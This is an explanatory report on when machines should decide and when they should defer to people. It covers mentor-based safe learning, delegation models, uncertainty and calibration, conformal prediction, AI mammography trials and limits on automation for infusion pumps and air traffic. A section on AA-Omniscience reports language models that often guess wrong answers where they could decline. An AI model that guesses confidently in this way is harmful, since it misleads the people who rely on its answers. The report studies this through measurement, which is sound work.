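The off-switch game has only one decision. Over many decisions, a machine could learn from a person's answers and gradually ask less. Most learning algorithms with proven performance guarantees try everything and correct their mistakes later, which doesn't work if a mistake is irreversible. A machine with no other information can't tell which of two untried actions is excellent and which is disastrous. Several theorists have therefore given it a mentor who can choose for it or show it what to do.

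*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that assigns probabilities to many models of the world. It selects the most probable models until they cover a share β of its belief, then picks the plan with the best worst case across those models. It defers to a mentor if the mentor seems likely to do noticeably better, or if every plan has a worst case of zero.

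Take any event that has never happened, such as a particular kind of disaster. For every true model of the world there is a twin that makes identical predictions until the event occurs, and then predicts zero reward forever. No observation can separate the two before the event, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent keeps the twin in mind and avoids the event. The probability that the agent never causes it for the first time is at least

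1 − (1 − β) / (*c* × *w*)

where *w* is the probability the agent gave the true model at the start and *c* is the twin's starting probability as a fraction of that. If *c* × *w* is 0.01, an agent with β = 0.9999 has at least a 99% chance of never causing the event. At β = 0.95 the formula gives a negative number, which guarantees nothing. Designers don't have to describe the disaster in advance, which is a remarkable property, but the agent is just as wary of unprecedented good events.

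Cohen and Hutter also proved that the agent eventually performs at least as well as its mentor, while its chance of asking falls to zero. They assume the true model is among those the agent considers. They don't show how long this takes, and the calculations are infeasible except for very simple sets of models.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, give rates and also show that, in the worst case, a machine whose rate of asking its mentor for help falls to zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. Their proof divides the possible situations into many small regions, where knowing the right action in one region doesn't help to find it in the next. A machine that rarely asks has to guess in most of them.

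The danger can be avoided under three conditions:

- The mentor's way of deciding is simple enough for a machine to learn when mistakes are harmless.
- An action that is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. A 3 mm spot on an X-ray, for example, should carry about the same risk as a 3.1 mm spot.
- The machine can measure how much a new situation differs from those it has already asked about.

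The machine then asks the mentor for help whenever a situation is too unfamiliar. As it makes more decisions, the amount by which its risk of catastrophe exceeds the mentor's falls towards zero, and so does the rate at which it asks for help. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extended the guarantee from avoiding catastrophe to doing the whole job nearly as well as the mentor.

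How often the machine has to ask depends on *n*, the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. For *T* decisions, the bound on the number of questions grows as *T* to the power (4*n* + 1)/(4*n* + 2) in the 2024 work and (2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2) in the 2025 work. For a million decisions, ignoring constants and logarithms, this gives roughly:

| Dimensions | Share of decisions with a question, 2024 | Share of decisions with a question, 2025 |
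|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3% |
| 10 | 72% | 53% |
| 100 | 97% | 93% |

These are bounds for the worst case, so a real system might ask much less. Plaut and colleagues expect that starting with a set of existing data would help considerably. But a patient or a busy sector of airspace surely takes more than ten numbers to describe, and at that size the guarantee allows a machine that is still asking about most of its decisions after a million of them. The researchers say that the 2025 algorithm isn't ready for practical use, partly because it needs perfect detection of unfamiliar situations. (Whether a machine can detect them even fairly well is a separate question.)

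The guarantees also assume that the mentor is competent. The machine ends up about as safe as its mentor, so a reckless mentor may make for a reckless machine. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better not to use such a machine at all if no mentor is almost perfectly safe. Their theorems show how an uncertain machine can make good use of a person who knows what to do, but they can't show that a person does know what to do in an uncertain situation.

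### The theory of delegation

Economists usually start from the opposite assumption. In Holmström's classic *On The Theory of Delegation*, a principal has the authority to decide, but an agent has better information and slightly different aims. The principal can let the agent choose within a permitted range. Political scientists apply the same idea to government. The textbook chapter *Delegation* (2013) explains that the principal is then typically a legislature and the agent a bureaucratic agency or an expert committee.

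The basic trade-off takes only a few lines of algebra. Suppose a controller wants an aircraft to reach a certain point at a certain time, and the loss is the square of the error in seconds. The controller can't predict the wind, which shifts the arrival time by a random amount with mean zero and variance *s*². A machine knows the wind exactly but has a bias *b*, because its designers gave too much weight to saving fuel, and so it always brings the aircraft in *b* seconds late. Then

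expected loss if the controller decides = *s*²

expected loss if the machine decides = *b*²

The controller should delegate if *b*² is less than *s*². With a bias of 20 seconds and a standard deviation of 30, the machine's loss is 400 and the controller's is 900, so the machine should decide. On a calm day with a standard deviation of 10, the controller's loss falls to 100, so the controller should decide. Greater uncertainty therefore favours delegation, which is the reverse of the panel's rule.

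Bendor and Meirowitz (2004), in *Spatial Models of Delegation*, examined which assumptions such results need. Surprisingly few results depend on the principal disliking risk, but many depend on the uncertainty being the same whichever policy the principal chooses. This second assumption is often false in practice. For example, a controller who leaves a larger gap between aircraft makes the wind matter less, and so needs the machine's expertise less.

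Anesi and Seidmann (2009) found in *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* that, even within this theory, the link between uncertainty and delegation may fail when there are only finitely many possible situations and the agent's bias is moderate. In that case, the principal may even prefer an amateur to an expert.

### Whose uncertainty counts

Real machines don't know the wind exactly. Let *m*² be the variance of the machine's own error and *h*² the variance of the person's error after using whatever information they have. The machine should decide if

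*b*² + *m*² < *h*²

The bias *b* may also be uncertain. If designers don't know exactly what the controller wants, *b* varies from case to case, and its variance adds to the machine's expected loss. In the table, the machine starts with a bias of 20 seconds and an error variance of 100, and the person starts with an error variance of 900. Different kinds of uncertainty then add 600.

| What becomes more uncertain | Machine's loss | Person's loss | Who should decide |
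|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 500 | 900 | Machine |
| The wind, for both of them equally | 1,100 | 1,500 | Machine |
| The wind, for the person only | 500 | 1,500 | Machine |
| The wind, for the machine only | 1,100 | 900 | Person |
| What the controller wants, for the machine only | 1,100 | 900 | Person |

The off-switch game and the delegation model are consistent because, in both, the decision should go to whoever is better informed, after allowing for any difference in aims. Uncertainty favours the person in the simplest off-switch game because the person knows what the action is worth and the machine doesn't. It favours the agent in the simplest delegation model because the agent knows the situation and the principal doesn't. Uncertainty that affects both parties equally doesn't change who should decide.

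A machine that only suggests an action might do better than either by combining their information. If their errors are independent and there is no bias, the best weighted average of the two estimates has an error variance of

*m*² × *h*² / (*m*² + *h*²)

If the machine's estimate has a variance of 100 and the person's has a variance of 900, and their errors are independent, the best weighted average of the two has a variance of 90, hardly better than the machine's alone. If both variances are 100, the average has a variance of 50. So a suggestion followed by human judgement can help most when the person knows about as much as the machine but makes different mistakes. Even then, the person has to give the machine's suggestion the right weight, and in many of the experiments on human-AI pairs people didn't.

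### The panel's rule reconsidered

The panel never specified whose uncertainty it meant. In its example of a clearance, uncertainty about whether the pilot will comply is a good reason to prefer the controller if the controller can hear that the pilot sounds confused and the machine can't, but it is no reason if the controller knows no more than the machine does. Uncertainty about whether an airline would prefer a delay or a detour also favours a person, who can ask the airline, while uncertainty about the wind probably favours the machine.

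Uncertainty that affects both the person and the machine can still support the rule indirectly, because the machine then makes more errors for the person to catch. But it can also make the person worse at catching them. Inaccurate advice harmed the pilots in Sarter and Schroeder's study most when the icing was unfamiliar, which is when the panel would most want them to decide.

The best argument for the rule is that the designers are uncertain too. They may not know how often the machine errs in untested conditions, or whether it contains a mistake like the wrong sign in Carey's example. The machine's confidence reveals neither. An upper limit set in advance protects against such mistakes even if nobody foresaw them, provided a person has the time and knowledge to notice a bad suggestion.

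Where designers can measure performance, they should compare the machine's errors with a person's in the same kind of case. In the sepsis study, for example, doctors may have done better than the AI in the most complex cases, which would make a limit for those cases reasonable. Difficulty alone would not justify one, since the cases are hard for doctors too.

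## Can a machine tell when it is too uncertain to decide?

An upper limit can vary between decisions of the same type. A hospital could let a machine clear the mammograms (X-rays of the breast) that are very probably normal and have it pass the others to a radiologist. Handing particular decisions to a person in this way is called deferral. It could save much of the work and still leave the doubtful cases to people, but only if the machine's confidence is a good guide to when it is wrong.

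### Noise, ignorance and the wrong categories

Statisticians usually divide uncertainty into two kinds. Aleatory uncertainty is noise that more data can't remove, such as the next gust of wind. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance that more data can reduce, such as uncertainty about a rare tumour when the training data held only a dozen examples. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) adds ontological uncertainty, which is about whether the model has the right variables and categories. For example, software that sorts photographs of eardrums into normal, fluid and infection has to divide 100% between those three answers, so it may well give one of them 98% even when the photograph shows a knee.

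Noise is a poor reason to hand a decision to a person, and lack of knowledge is a good reason only if the person knows more. The best reason is that a case doesn't fit any of the model's categories. For example, any doctor can recognise a kneecap, even if the model has no category for it. But the model's percentages are least likely to reveal this kind of uncertainty.

It would help to measure noise and ignorance separately, but so far nobody can do this reliably. The line between them depends partly on the model. For a program that has only radar data, uncertainty about whether a pilot will follow a clearance is noise, but some of it becomes reducible ignorance if the program can also process the pilot's voice. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) describes tests on a large set of images in which measures of noise detected unfamiliar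 images about as well as measures of ignorance did. Both also did about equally well at predicting where human labellers would disagree, which is supposed to be noise.

*Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2025) shows that common methods of estimating uncertainty overstate noise and understate ignorance when the model is biased. Roughly, when a model is too simple to capture a pattern, these methods count the pattern as noise. A machine that deferred only when its measured ignorance was high would therefore defer too rarely.

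*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that researchers use these two terms for too many different ideas, and starts its own analysis from the decision. This approach suits deferral, because a designer mainly needs to know how likely the machine's choice is to be wrong.

### Calibration

A machine is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right. Suppose it recommends turns for 200 pairs of airliners, with 90% confidence for 100 pairs and 60% for the other 100. If it is calibrated, about 90 of the first 100 turns and 60 of the second 100 will be right. If only 75 of the first 100 are right, it is overconfident.

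A machine needs more than calibration to identify which decisions it should leave to a person. A machine that is right 75% of the time and reports 75% confidence in every recommendation is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which recommendations a person should check. It is easier to fix a machine whose percentages are all too high but whose errors are still concentrated among its least confident recommendations, because a designer can use past results to correct the percentages.

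Calibration can also hide large differences between groups. Of the 100 turns at 90% confidence, suppose 80 were in clear weather, with 78 right, and 20 were in storms, with 12 right. The total is 90, so the machine looks calibrated. But a controller handling a storm would be relying on recommendations labeled 90% confident that are wrong 40% of the time.

### Where to put the threshold

In 1970, C. K. Chow analysed pattern-recognition machines that can reject doubtful cases. Let *q* be the probability that the machine's choice is right, *C* the cost of a wrong decision and *d* the cost of passing the case to a person. Deciding automatically has an expected loss of (1 − *q*) × *C* and deferring has a loss of *d*, so the machine should decide only if

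1 − *q* ≤ *d* / *C*

If an error costs 1,000 and a deferral costs 20, the machine should defer whenever its chance of being wrong is above 2%. This applies the earlier comparison between suggesting and acting to one case at a time, and assumes for simplicity that the person always gets deferred cases right.

A stricter threshold reduces errors among the automatic decisions but leaves more work for people. The table shows this trade-off for 10,000 invented cases. The machine decides the safest group first, then riskier groups are added.

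| Group added | Error rate in that group | Share decided automatically | Error rate among automatic decisions | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 easiest | 0.1% | 50% | 0.10% | 105,000 |
| Next 3,000 | 1% | 80% | 0.44% | 75,000 |
| Next 1,500 | 5% | 95% | 1.16% | 120,000 |
| Last 500 | 20% | 100% | 2.10% | 210,000 |

Chow's rule stops automating at 80% of cases, where the loss is lowest. A designer who looked only at the error rate among automatic decisions could easily automate too many. At 95%, that rate is 1.16%, below the 2% threshold, but the last group added has an error rate of 5%.

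Chow's rule uses one fixed cost for a deferral, although people are worse at some cases than others. Learning to defer is a method that also models the person's errors. If *h* is the probability that the person gets this particular case wrong, the machine should defer only if

(1 − *q*) × *C* > *h* × *C* + *d*

If the machine errs 10% of the time on a blurred image and a radiologist errs 20% of the time, the machine would defer to the radiologist under Chow's threshold of 2% but keep the image under learning to defer. If the machine errs 4% of the time on an image and the radiologist 0.5%, the machine would defer under both rules, because reducing the error rate by 3.5 percentage points is worth 35 and deferral costs 20.

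This is an improvement, but it requires much more data. The designer needs cases with known answers and a record of what people decided about them, and that record goes out of date as staff change. People may also decide differently once they know the machine has deferred, as clinicians did in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment.

### A guarantee from 999 cases

Chow's rule works only if *q* is accurate. Conformal prediction gives a guarantee even if the model's probabilities are badly wrong. The simplest version, split conformal prediction, works as follows with a 1% error target.

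1. Train the model, then take 999 new cases with known answers. These are the calibration cases.
2. Score each case by how badly the model did on it. A common score is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right answer.
3. Sort the scores and take the 990th smallest as the threshold, because (999 + 1) × 0.99 = 990.
4. For a new case, calculate the score that each possible answer would get if it were right. Keep every answer with a score at or below the threshold. These answers form the prediction set.

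Suppose the 990th score is 0.93. The prediction set then contains every answer the model gives a probability of at least 7%. If the eardrum software gives 60% to infection, 36% to fluid and 4% to normal, the set contains infection and fluid. A designer could let the machine decide when the set has exactly one answer and defer otherwise.

The set is guaranteed to contain the right answer at least 99% of the time if the new case comes from the same source as the 999. Its score is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places when all the scores are put in order. The probability that it falls in one of the first 990 places, where it is at or below the threshold, is 990/1,000. The guarantee doesn't require a good model, but a bad one produces large sets and therefore many deferrals.

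The 99% is an average, first of all over possible sets of calibration cases. A hospital calibrates only once, and its 999 cases might happen to be easy ones. The true miss rate will be between about 0.5% and 1.7% in 95% of calibrations with 999 cases.

The guarantee is also an average over kinds of patient. If 1% of patients have a rare disease, the method could miss it in all of them and still meet a 1% error target. A designer who knows about the disease in advance can calibrate on those patients separately, but needs at least 99 of them for the same target. With fewer, the method can meet the guarantee only by including every possible answer in its set.

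The requirement that new cases come from the same source is the hardest to meet. A new scanner, a different population or a change in how pilots respond to clearances can violate it, and the calculation does not detect the violation.

For automated decisions there is a further catch, which is easy to miss. The guarantee covers all prediction sets, whereas the machine decides only the cases with a single answer. Suppose that out of 1,000 new patients, 100 get one-answer sets. The target allows about ten misses in the whole 1,000, and all ten could be among those 100, so a "1%" guarantee is compatible with a 10% error rate in automatic decisions. In general

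highest possible error rate among automatic decisions = error target / share decided automatically

The worst case is plausible, though not inevitable, because a set with one answer has fewer chances to include the right one. A designer who wants a 1% limit on automatic errors has to measure the errors among the cases the machine would decide.

### Breast screening in Germany

Breast screening is the best field test of these ideas so far. In many European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram, though most show no cancer. In 2022, Leibig and colleagues proposed "decision referral", in which an AI classifies examinations when it is confident they are normal or highly suspicious and refers the uncertain ones to radiologists. The combination did better on past mammograms than either the AI or the radiologists alone.

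*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes the same approach in Germany's national programme, except that radiologists made every decision. It covers 461,818 women at 12 sites. Some of the researchers worked for Vara, the company that makes the AI. The system tagged 57% of examinations as normal. It also had a "safety net" for the most suspicious 1.5%, which alerted a radiologist only after they had judged the examination unsuspicious. It gave no assessment of the rest. If either radiologist found an examination suspicious, a conference of radiologists decided whether to recall the woman for more tests.

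With AI, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without it, which is no clear difference. The safety net displayed 2,233 alerts. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of them, and 204 of the women in those cases had cancer.

These figures depend heavily on statistical adjustment. Radiologists chose whether to use the AI viewer for each examination, and some used it mainly for examinations already tagged normal. When the researchers learned of this, they replaced their planned analysis with one that weighted the cases to make the two groups comparable. Before weighting, radiologists recalled more women with AI than without it (44.5 against 38.4 per 1,000), and the detection rate was only slightly higher with AI (6.4 against 6.0 per 1,000). Several other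 methods of adjustment gave results similar to the main analysis, which is reassuring, though a randomised trial would be better.

Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if the AI had cleared the normal-tagged examinations by itself. The AI group had 154,891 of these examinations, from which radiologists had recalled 1,905 women and found 20 cancers. Automatic clearing would have missed those 20 cancers and spared 1,885 women a needless recall. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and recalls 15% lower. Radiologists would have had 57% fewer examinations to read.

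But the 20 cancers are only the ones that radiologists noticed. They spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations tagged normal and 30 seconds on those with no tag, so they may have looked less carefully at the ones tagged normal. Cancers that both the AI and the radiologists missed show up later as interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings. Eisemann and colleagues had not yet counted these.

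### The Swedish trial

A randomised trial in Sweden, called MASAI, did count them. The AI scored each examination from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, one radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10. Radiologists also saw the AI's findings. In the control group, two radiologists read every examination.

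*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for almost 106,000 women. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The ratio is 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the trial doesn't prove that interval cancers fell, but it narrowly rules out a rise of 20%, the margin the researchers set in advance. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches, rose from 73.8% to 80.5%. Specificity, the share of healthy women screening correctly clears, was 98.5% in both groups.

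The table compares the two studies. The Swedish figures for detection and workload come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper. The Swedish recall figures come from an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, which *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises.

| | Germany | Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| Who reads an examination that the AI rates as low-risk | Two radiologists | One radiologist |
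| Who reads one that it rates as high-risk | Two radiologists, with a late alert | Two radiologists |
| Cancers found per 1,000, with AI and without | 6.7 and 5.7 | 6.4 and 5.0 |
| Women recalled, with AI and without | 3.7% and 3.8% | 2.2% and 2.0% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000, with AI and without | Not yet counted | 1.55 and 1.76 |
| Reading work | Less time on examinations tagged normal | 44% less |

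The Swedish rule uses the AI's score to decide how many people look at an examination, and at least one person always does. This is good evidence that a measured score can direct human attention safely. The evidence for letting the machine clear women on its own is much weaker, because it consists of calculations from examinations that radiologists did read.

A threshold that works in one place also needs checking in the next. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* evaluates Google's mammography system in Britain's National Health Service. On 115,973 past mammograms, the AI caught 54% of cancers and the first human reader caught 44%, counting cancers that appeared up to 39 months later. The researchers then ran the AI on live cases at 12 sites, without letting it influence care, and had to change the threshold because the new images differed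 from the old ones.

Software updates cause the same problem. In Norwegian data, a newer version of the AI used in the Swedish trial gave the top score of 10 to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for an older version. If a hospital had kept the rule "two readers for a score of 10", the rule would have selected different cases after the update. Vara's models changed three times during the German study.

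### How often language models guess

A mammography system chooses between a few answers, while a language model can produce almost any text, which makes its confidence harder to define. One measure is the probability the model gives to each word. This can be misleading, because the same fact can be worded in many ways and the probability is split between them. Another is to ask the model how confident it is, as a percentage. A third is to ask the same question several times and see how often the answers agree, although a model that has learned something false may repeat it every time. *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024) describes training a second model to predict the first one's uncertainty, but the second model's estimate may be uncertain too.

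The simplest test is whether a model declines to answer when it would otherwise give a wrong answer. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), by Jackson, Keating and colleagues at the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis, introduced a benchmark of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software engineering. The firm reported that when the benchmark launched in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one (Artificial Analysis, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025).

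The firm measures guessing with what it calls the hallucination rate, defined in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

This rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model failed to answer correctly. Rates differ widely between leading models. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Newer models don't necessarily guess less. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra at 59% and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol at 55%.

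A rate of 50% doesn't mean half of a model's answers are wrong. The next table converts the firm's published scores into results per 100 questions, leaving out partial answers. The figures are approximate, and those for the two Claude models assume the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Share of its answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 4% |
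| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 21% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 13% |

This is the same trade-off as in Chow's rule. Argon answers about half of the questions and is rarely wrong, while Fable answers about nine in ten and makes six times as many errors. Which is better depends on how serious an error would be. Fable is clearly better for a pub quiz, but for drug doses Argon's lower error rate might be worth the lost answers.

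The firm's net score adds a point for a right answer, subtracts a point for a wrong one and gives nothing for declining, so a model maximises its score by answering whenever it is more than 50% confident. On a test that counts only right answers, a model maximises its score by guessing whenever it is unsure. Neither rule would be acceptable for a decision with a 1% error limit, so a good score on either test isn't evidence that the model will defer when it should in high-risk work.

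A model that often guesses may still have a useful measure of its own uncertainty. Repeated attempts might disagree on the questions Fable gets wrong, and a designer could then catch many of the errors by setting a threshold for agreement, but the benchmark doesn't test this. It also consists of separate factual questions, whereas a model in use may take dozens of steps that depend on one another. If each of 50 steps has an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance that all are right is about 61%.

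### Settings that permit a limit based on confidence

Mammography suits this kind of limit well. Hospitals have huge numbers of similar images, they learn within a few years which women had cancer, and a woman isn't harmed if a radiologist looks at her images an hour later. Few high-risk decisions have all these advantages.

A machine's confidence is especially hard to calibrate for very rare errors. Split conformal prediction needs at least 99 calibration cases for a target error rate of 1%, 9,999 for one in 10,000, and almost ten million for one in ten million. An air traffic service could probably collect enough conflicts to learn how often a machine recommends an inefficient turn, but it couldn't collect enough collisions to calibrate the machine's confidence that a turn won't cause one.

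Language models can meet the conditions in narrow, repetitive work with checkable answers, such as sorting insurance claims by type. In open-ended work, there may be no agreed right answer to calibrate against, and future requests may be very different from current ones, so an uncertainty threshold copied from a factual quiz would be nearly meaningless.

A machine's confidence scores can still be useful when nobody can calibrate them, as long as they only make the machine more cautious. If a machine reports low confidence in a clearance, the controller should probably take a closer look, and a false alarm usually takes up only a little time. High confidence should count for much less, because the machine may be confident because the case lies outside its categories. A designer could therefore let unproven confidence scores lower the level of automation below a fixed upper limit, but require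 results from many comparable cases before letting them raise it.

Too many false alarms would exhaust the human attention that deferral is meant to save, so even the cautious use needs some tuning. Deferral also assumes someone is available to take the case. If a computer's uncertainty becomes too high one second before V1, it can't usefully hand the decision to the pilot and needs a safe default action.

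## How can complexity and risk be turned into a written limit?

The National Research Council panel gave no threshold for uncertainty or risk, so two engineers could apply its rule to the same machine and reach different answers. A usable limit has to be specific enough for an inspector to tell whether a machine has broken it. A designer could write one in six steps:

1. Divide the machine's job into separate decisions. "Controls pain relief" is too broad to have a level, but "stops the morphine when breathing slows" is narrow enough.
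2. Rate each decision for the worst harm a wrong choice could plausibly do, whether anyone could undo it, how many people it affects, how much time a person would have, and how complex it is.
3. Assign the highest level of automation permitted for that decision.
4. State the operating conditions, meaning the circumstances in which the machine may use that level.
5. State what the machine does when those conditions don't hold.
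6. Name the people who may change the limit and the evidence they need.

A cautious rule for the third step starts every decision that could kill or permanently injure someone at level 4. The designer may choose a higher level if people would usually respond too late and an unneeded action would do little damage, or if results from many comparable cases show that the machine does less harm when it acts alone. Decisions with minor, reversible effects can have a higher level without that evidence.

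### A hospital infusion pump

An infusion pump pushes a drug into a patient's vein at a controlled rate. After surgery, a hospital may fill one with morphine and give the patient a button to request a dose. Too much morphine can stop a patient's breathing.

*Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020) compares four designs for giving pain medication. The first is a simple drip that gives a fixed amount. The second is a more automated pump that chooses doses from the time of day and body sensors, but the sensors can't measure how much pain the patient feels. The third lets the patient squeeze a trigger for a dose, with a lockout of typically 6 to 10 minutes between doses and a maximum total over 1 to 4 hours. The fourth keeps the trigger and adds software that chooses a suitable dose for the patient and the disease and prevents an overdose.

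The table applies the second and third steps to a pump of the fourth kind, in a hospital with 400 of them. The ratings and levels are illustrative.

| Decision (illustrative) | Worst plausible harm | Can staff undo it? | People affected | Time available | Complexity | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give a small requested dose within the prescription | Drowsiness | It wears off | 1 | Minutes | Low | 7 |
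| Stop the morphine when breathing slows | Pain returns | Yes | 1 | A few minutes at most | Low | 7 |
| Restart the morphine after such a stop | Death | Partly, with an antidote | 1 | Up to an hour | Medium | 4 |
| Raise the patient's hourly maximum | Death | Partly, with an antidote | 1 | Up to an hour | High | 4 |
| Change the settings on every pump | Many deaths | Partly | 400 | Days | High | 4 |

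At level 7 the pump acts and then always informs a nurse. Stopping the morphine also needs a minimum of level 7, because a patient who is barely breathing can't wait for approval. Restarting it has a lower limit because, as with restarting a reactor, there is time to find out what went wrong.

For the decision to stop, the remaining steps might read as follows. The pump may stop morphine by itself if a working sensor shows fewer than eight breaths a minute for 30 seconds in an adult. It must sound an alarm at the bedside and at the nurses' station. If the sensor falls off, the pump switches to a lower fixed maximum and calls a nurse. A nurse may take manual control at any time. Only the hospital's medicines committee, never the software, may extend the permission to other drugs or patients, and it must first review the results so far.

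A tester with a stopwatch and a simulated patient can check whether the pump follows each of these sentences, but deciding whether eight breaths is the right number requires evidence from real patients. The limit has to be specific to morphine rather than cover "stopping the infusion" of any drug, because some patients depend on an infused drug to keep up their blood pressure, and a pump that stopped it could kill them within minutes.

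### Rating complexity

Designers can measure harm in injuries and time in minutes, but complexity has no natural unit. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode*, use three kinds of complexity that Wood distinguished in 1986:

- Component complexity is the number of steps and pieces of information in a task.
- Coordinative complexity is how far the parts of the task depend on one another.
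- Dynamic complexity is how much the world changes while someone is doing the task.

Raising a patient's maximum hourly dose of morphine scores high on all three. The decision depends on the patient's age, kidney function and pain. Another sedative can change how much morphine is safe, and the patient's condition changes from hour to hour.

Complexity can do harm indirectly, by making a machine more likely to choose wrongly. Irons and colleagues also cite research showing that it makes the machine's errors harder for people to find and correct. Human review may therefore be least reliable for complex decisions, which seem to need it most. Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems*, suggest raising a system's risk rating when its decisions are complex. They contrast a robot vacuum cleaner, which only has to stop, turn or drive, with a driverless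 car, which has to predict what pedestrians will do. In their scheme, a higher rating means the developer needs evidence from several independent kinds of test.

### Three schemes for choosing a level

Cummings (2014), in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, chooses the degree of automation by the kind of thinking a task requires.

| Kind of task | Example from flying | Role of the machine |
|---|---|---|
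| Skill-based: practised and nearly automatic | Holding a steady height and heading | Best candidate for automation, if its sensors are reliable |
| Rule-based: choosing and following a procedure | Responding to an engine warning light | Possible candidate, if the rules are well tested |
| Knowledge-based: no ready procedure | Deciding in 2009 to land an airliner on the Hudson River | Organises and filters information |
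| Expertise: judgement gained in very different conditions | Handling failures after experience of many others | Assists a person |

Uncertainty tends to rise from the first row to the last. The condition about sensors is valuable, and MCAS would have failed it because it relied on one sensor at a time. The lower half of the scheme is out of date. Cummings judged in 2014 that knowledge-based reasoning was beyond computers "for now", and described a recent breakthrough in which a program recognised cats in unlabelled images with 15.8% accuracy. The scheme also ignores harm, so parking a car and landing an airliner can both count as skill-based.

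Huang and Messina (2007), in *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework*, describe how a US working group on unmanned vehicles and robots measured autonomy along three axes: the complexity of the mission, the complexity of the environment and the machine's independence from people. RoboticLab's *Autonomy levels* describes the framework as a way to combine the results of several tests into one level, rather than a test itself. Separating the mission from the environment helps a designer write operating conditions. For example, a pump moved from a ward to an ambulance does the same job in a harder environment. But the framework doesn't determine how autonomous a machine should be, and none of its axes measures harm.

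Irons and colleagues wanted a method that people with no training in human factors could use. Their method recommends one of three modes: automation, in which the machine does the whole task; augmentation, in which the machine informs or recommends and a person decides; and collaboration, in which the two go back and forth until they reach a decision. The method's 18 criteria include complexity, uncertainty, the need to maintain skills, and the stakes. An answer scores 0 if it favours automation, 2 if it favours keeping a person involved, and 4 if it favours collaboration. The researchers multiplied each score by a weight and added the results.

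Irons and colleagues tried this on nine scientific tasks, whose totals ranged from 16 to 35. Photographing biological specimens had the lowest total and was the only task that came out as suitable for automation, yet it was one of only three tasks rated as high-stakes. None of the three tasks that scored 35 was high-stakes. The stakes had one of the largest weights, but a routine task could still score so few points on other factors that its stakes hardly mattered. They acknowledge that some factors may have to override the total, such as an ethical reason for a person to decide. In a safety limit, severe harm should also override it.

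Their trial also shows how inconsistently people apply words such as "high" and "medium". Two researchers rated each task, and they gave directly opposite answers for about 20% of the scores and differed by one step on another 15%. An inspector would apply a definition such as "a nurse can reverse the effect within ten minutes" more consistently.

### Simple flights for the computer, complex ones for controllers

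Air traffic researchers have made the most progress on a limit based on complexity. Maastricht Upper Area Control Centre, which handles traffic above 24,500 feet over Belgium, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and part of Germany, is developing a system in which a computer would handle routine flights and controllers would handle complex ones. The level of automation would therefore vary by flight, whereas the panel's rule sets one level for each type of decision, whichever aircraft it concerns. *Towards Human-Automation Teamwork in Shared En-Route Air Traffic Control* gives the main argument for dividing traffic this way, which is that controllers who fully handle some of the traffic stay involved and keep their skills.

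*Contributing Factors to Flight-Centric Complexity in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (De Rooij, Stienstra and colleagues, 2023) describes three stages of automation. In the first, a controller must approve how the computer handles each flight. In the second, the computer selects and handles basic flights without approval, but controllers remain responsible and can take any flight back. In the third, the computer runs a whole sector of basic traffic that no controller monitors.

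Their example of a basic flight crosses the sector at an altitude no other aircraft is using, has no conflicts and doesn't need to climb or descend. To find out what makes a flight complex, they showed 15 Maastricht controllers 36 still pictures of traffic. Each controller saw the same background traffic throughout, while the position and destination of one flight changed. The controllers marked which other aircraft affected that flight, then rated its complexity from 0 to 100. The researchers compared the answers with measurable features, such as the time until two aircraft are closest, the angle between their paths and the altitude change required.

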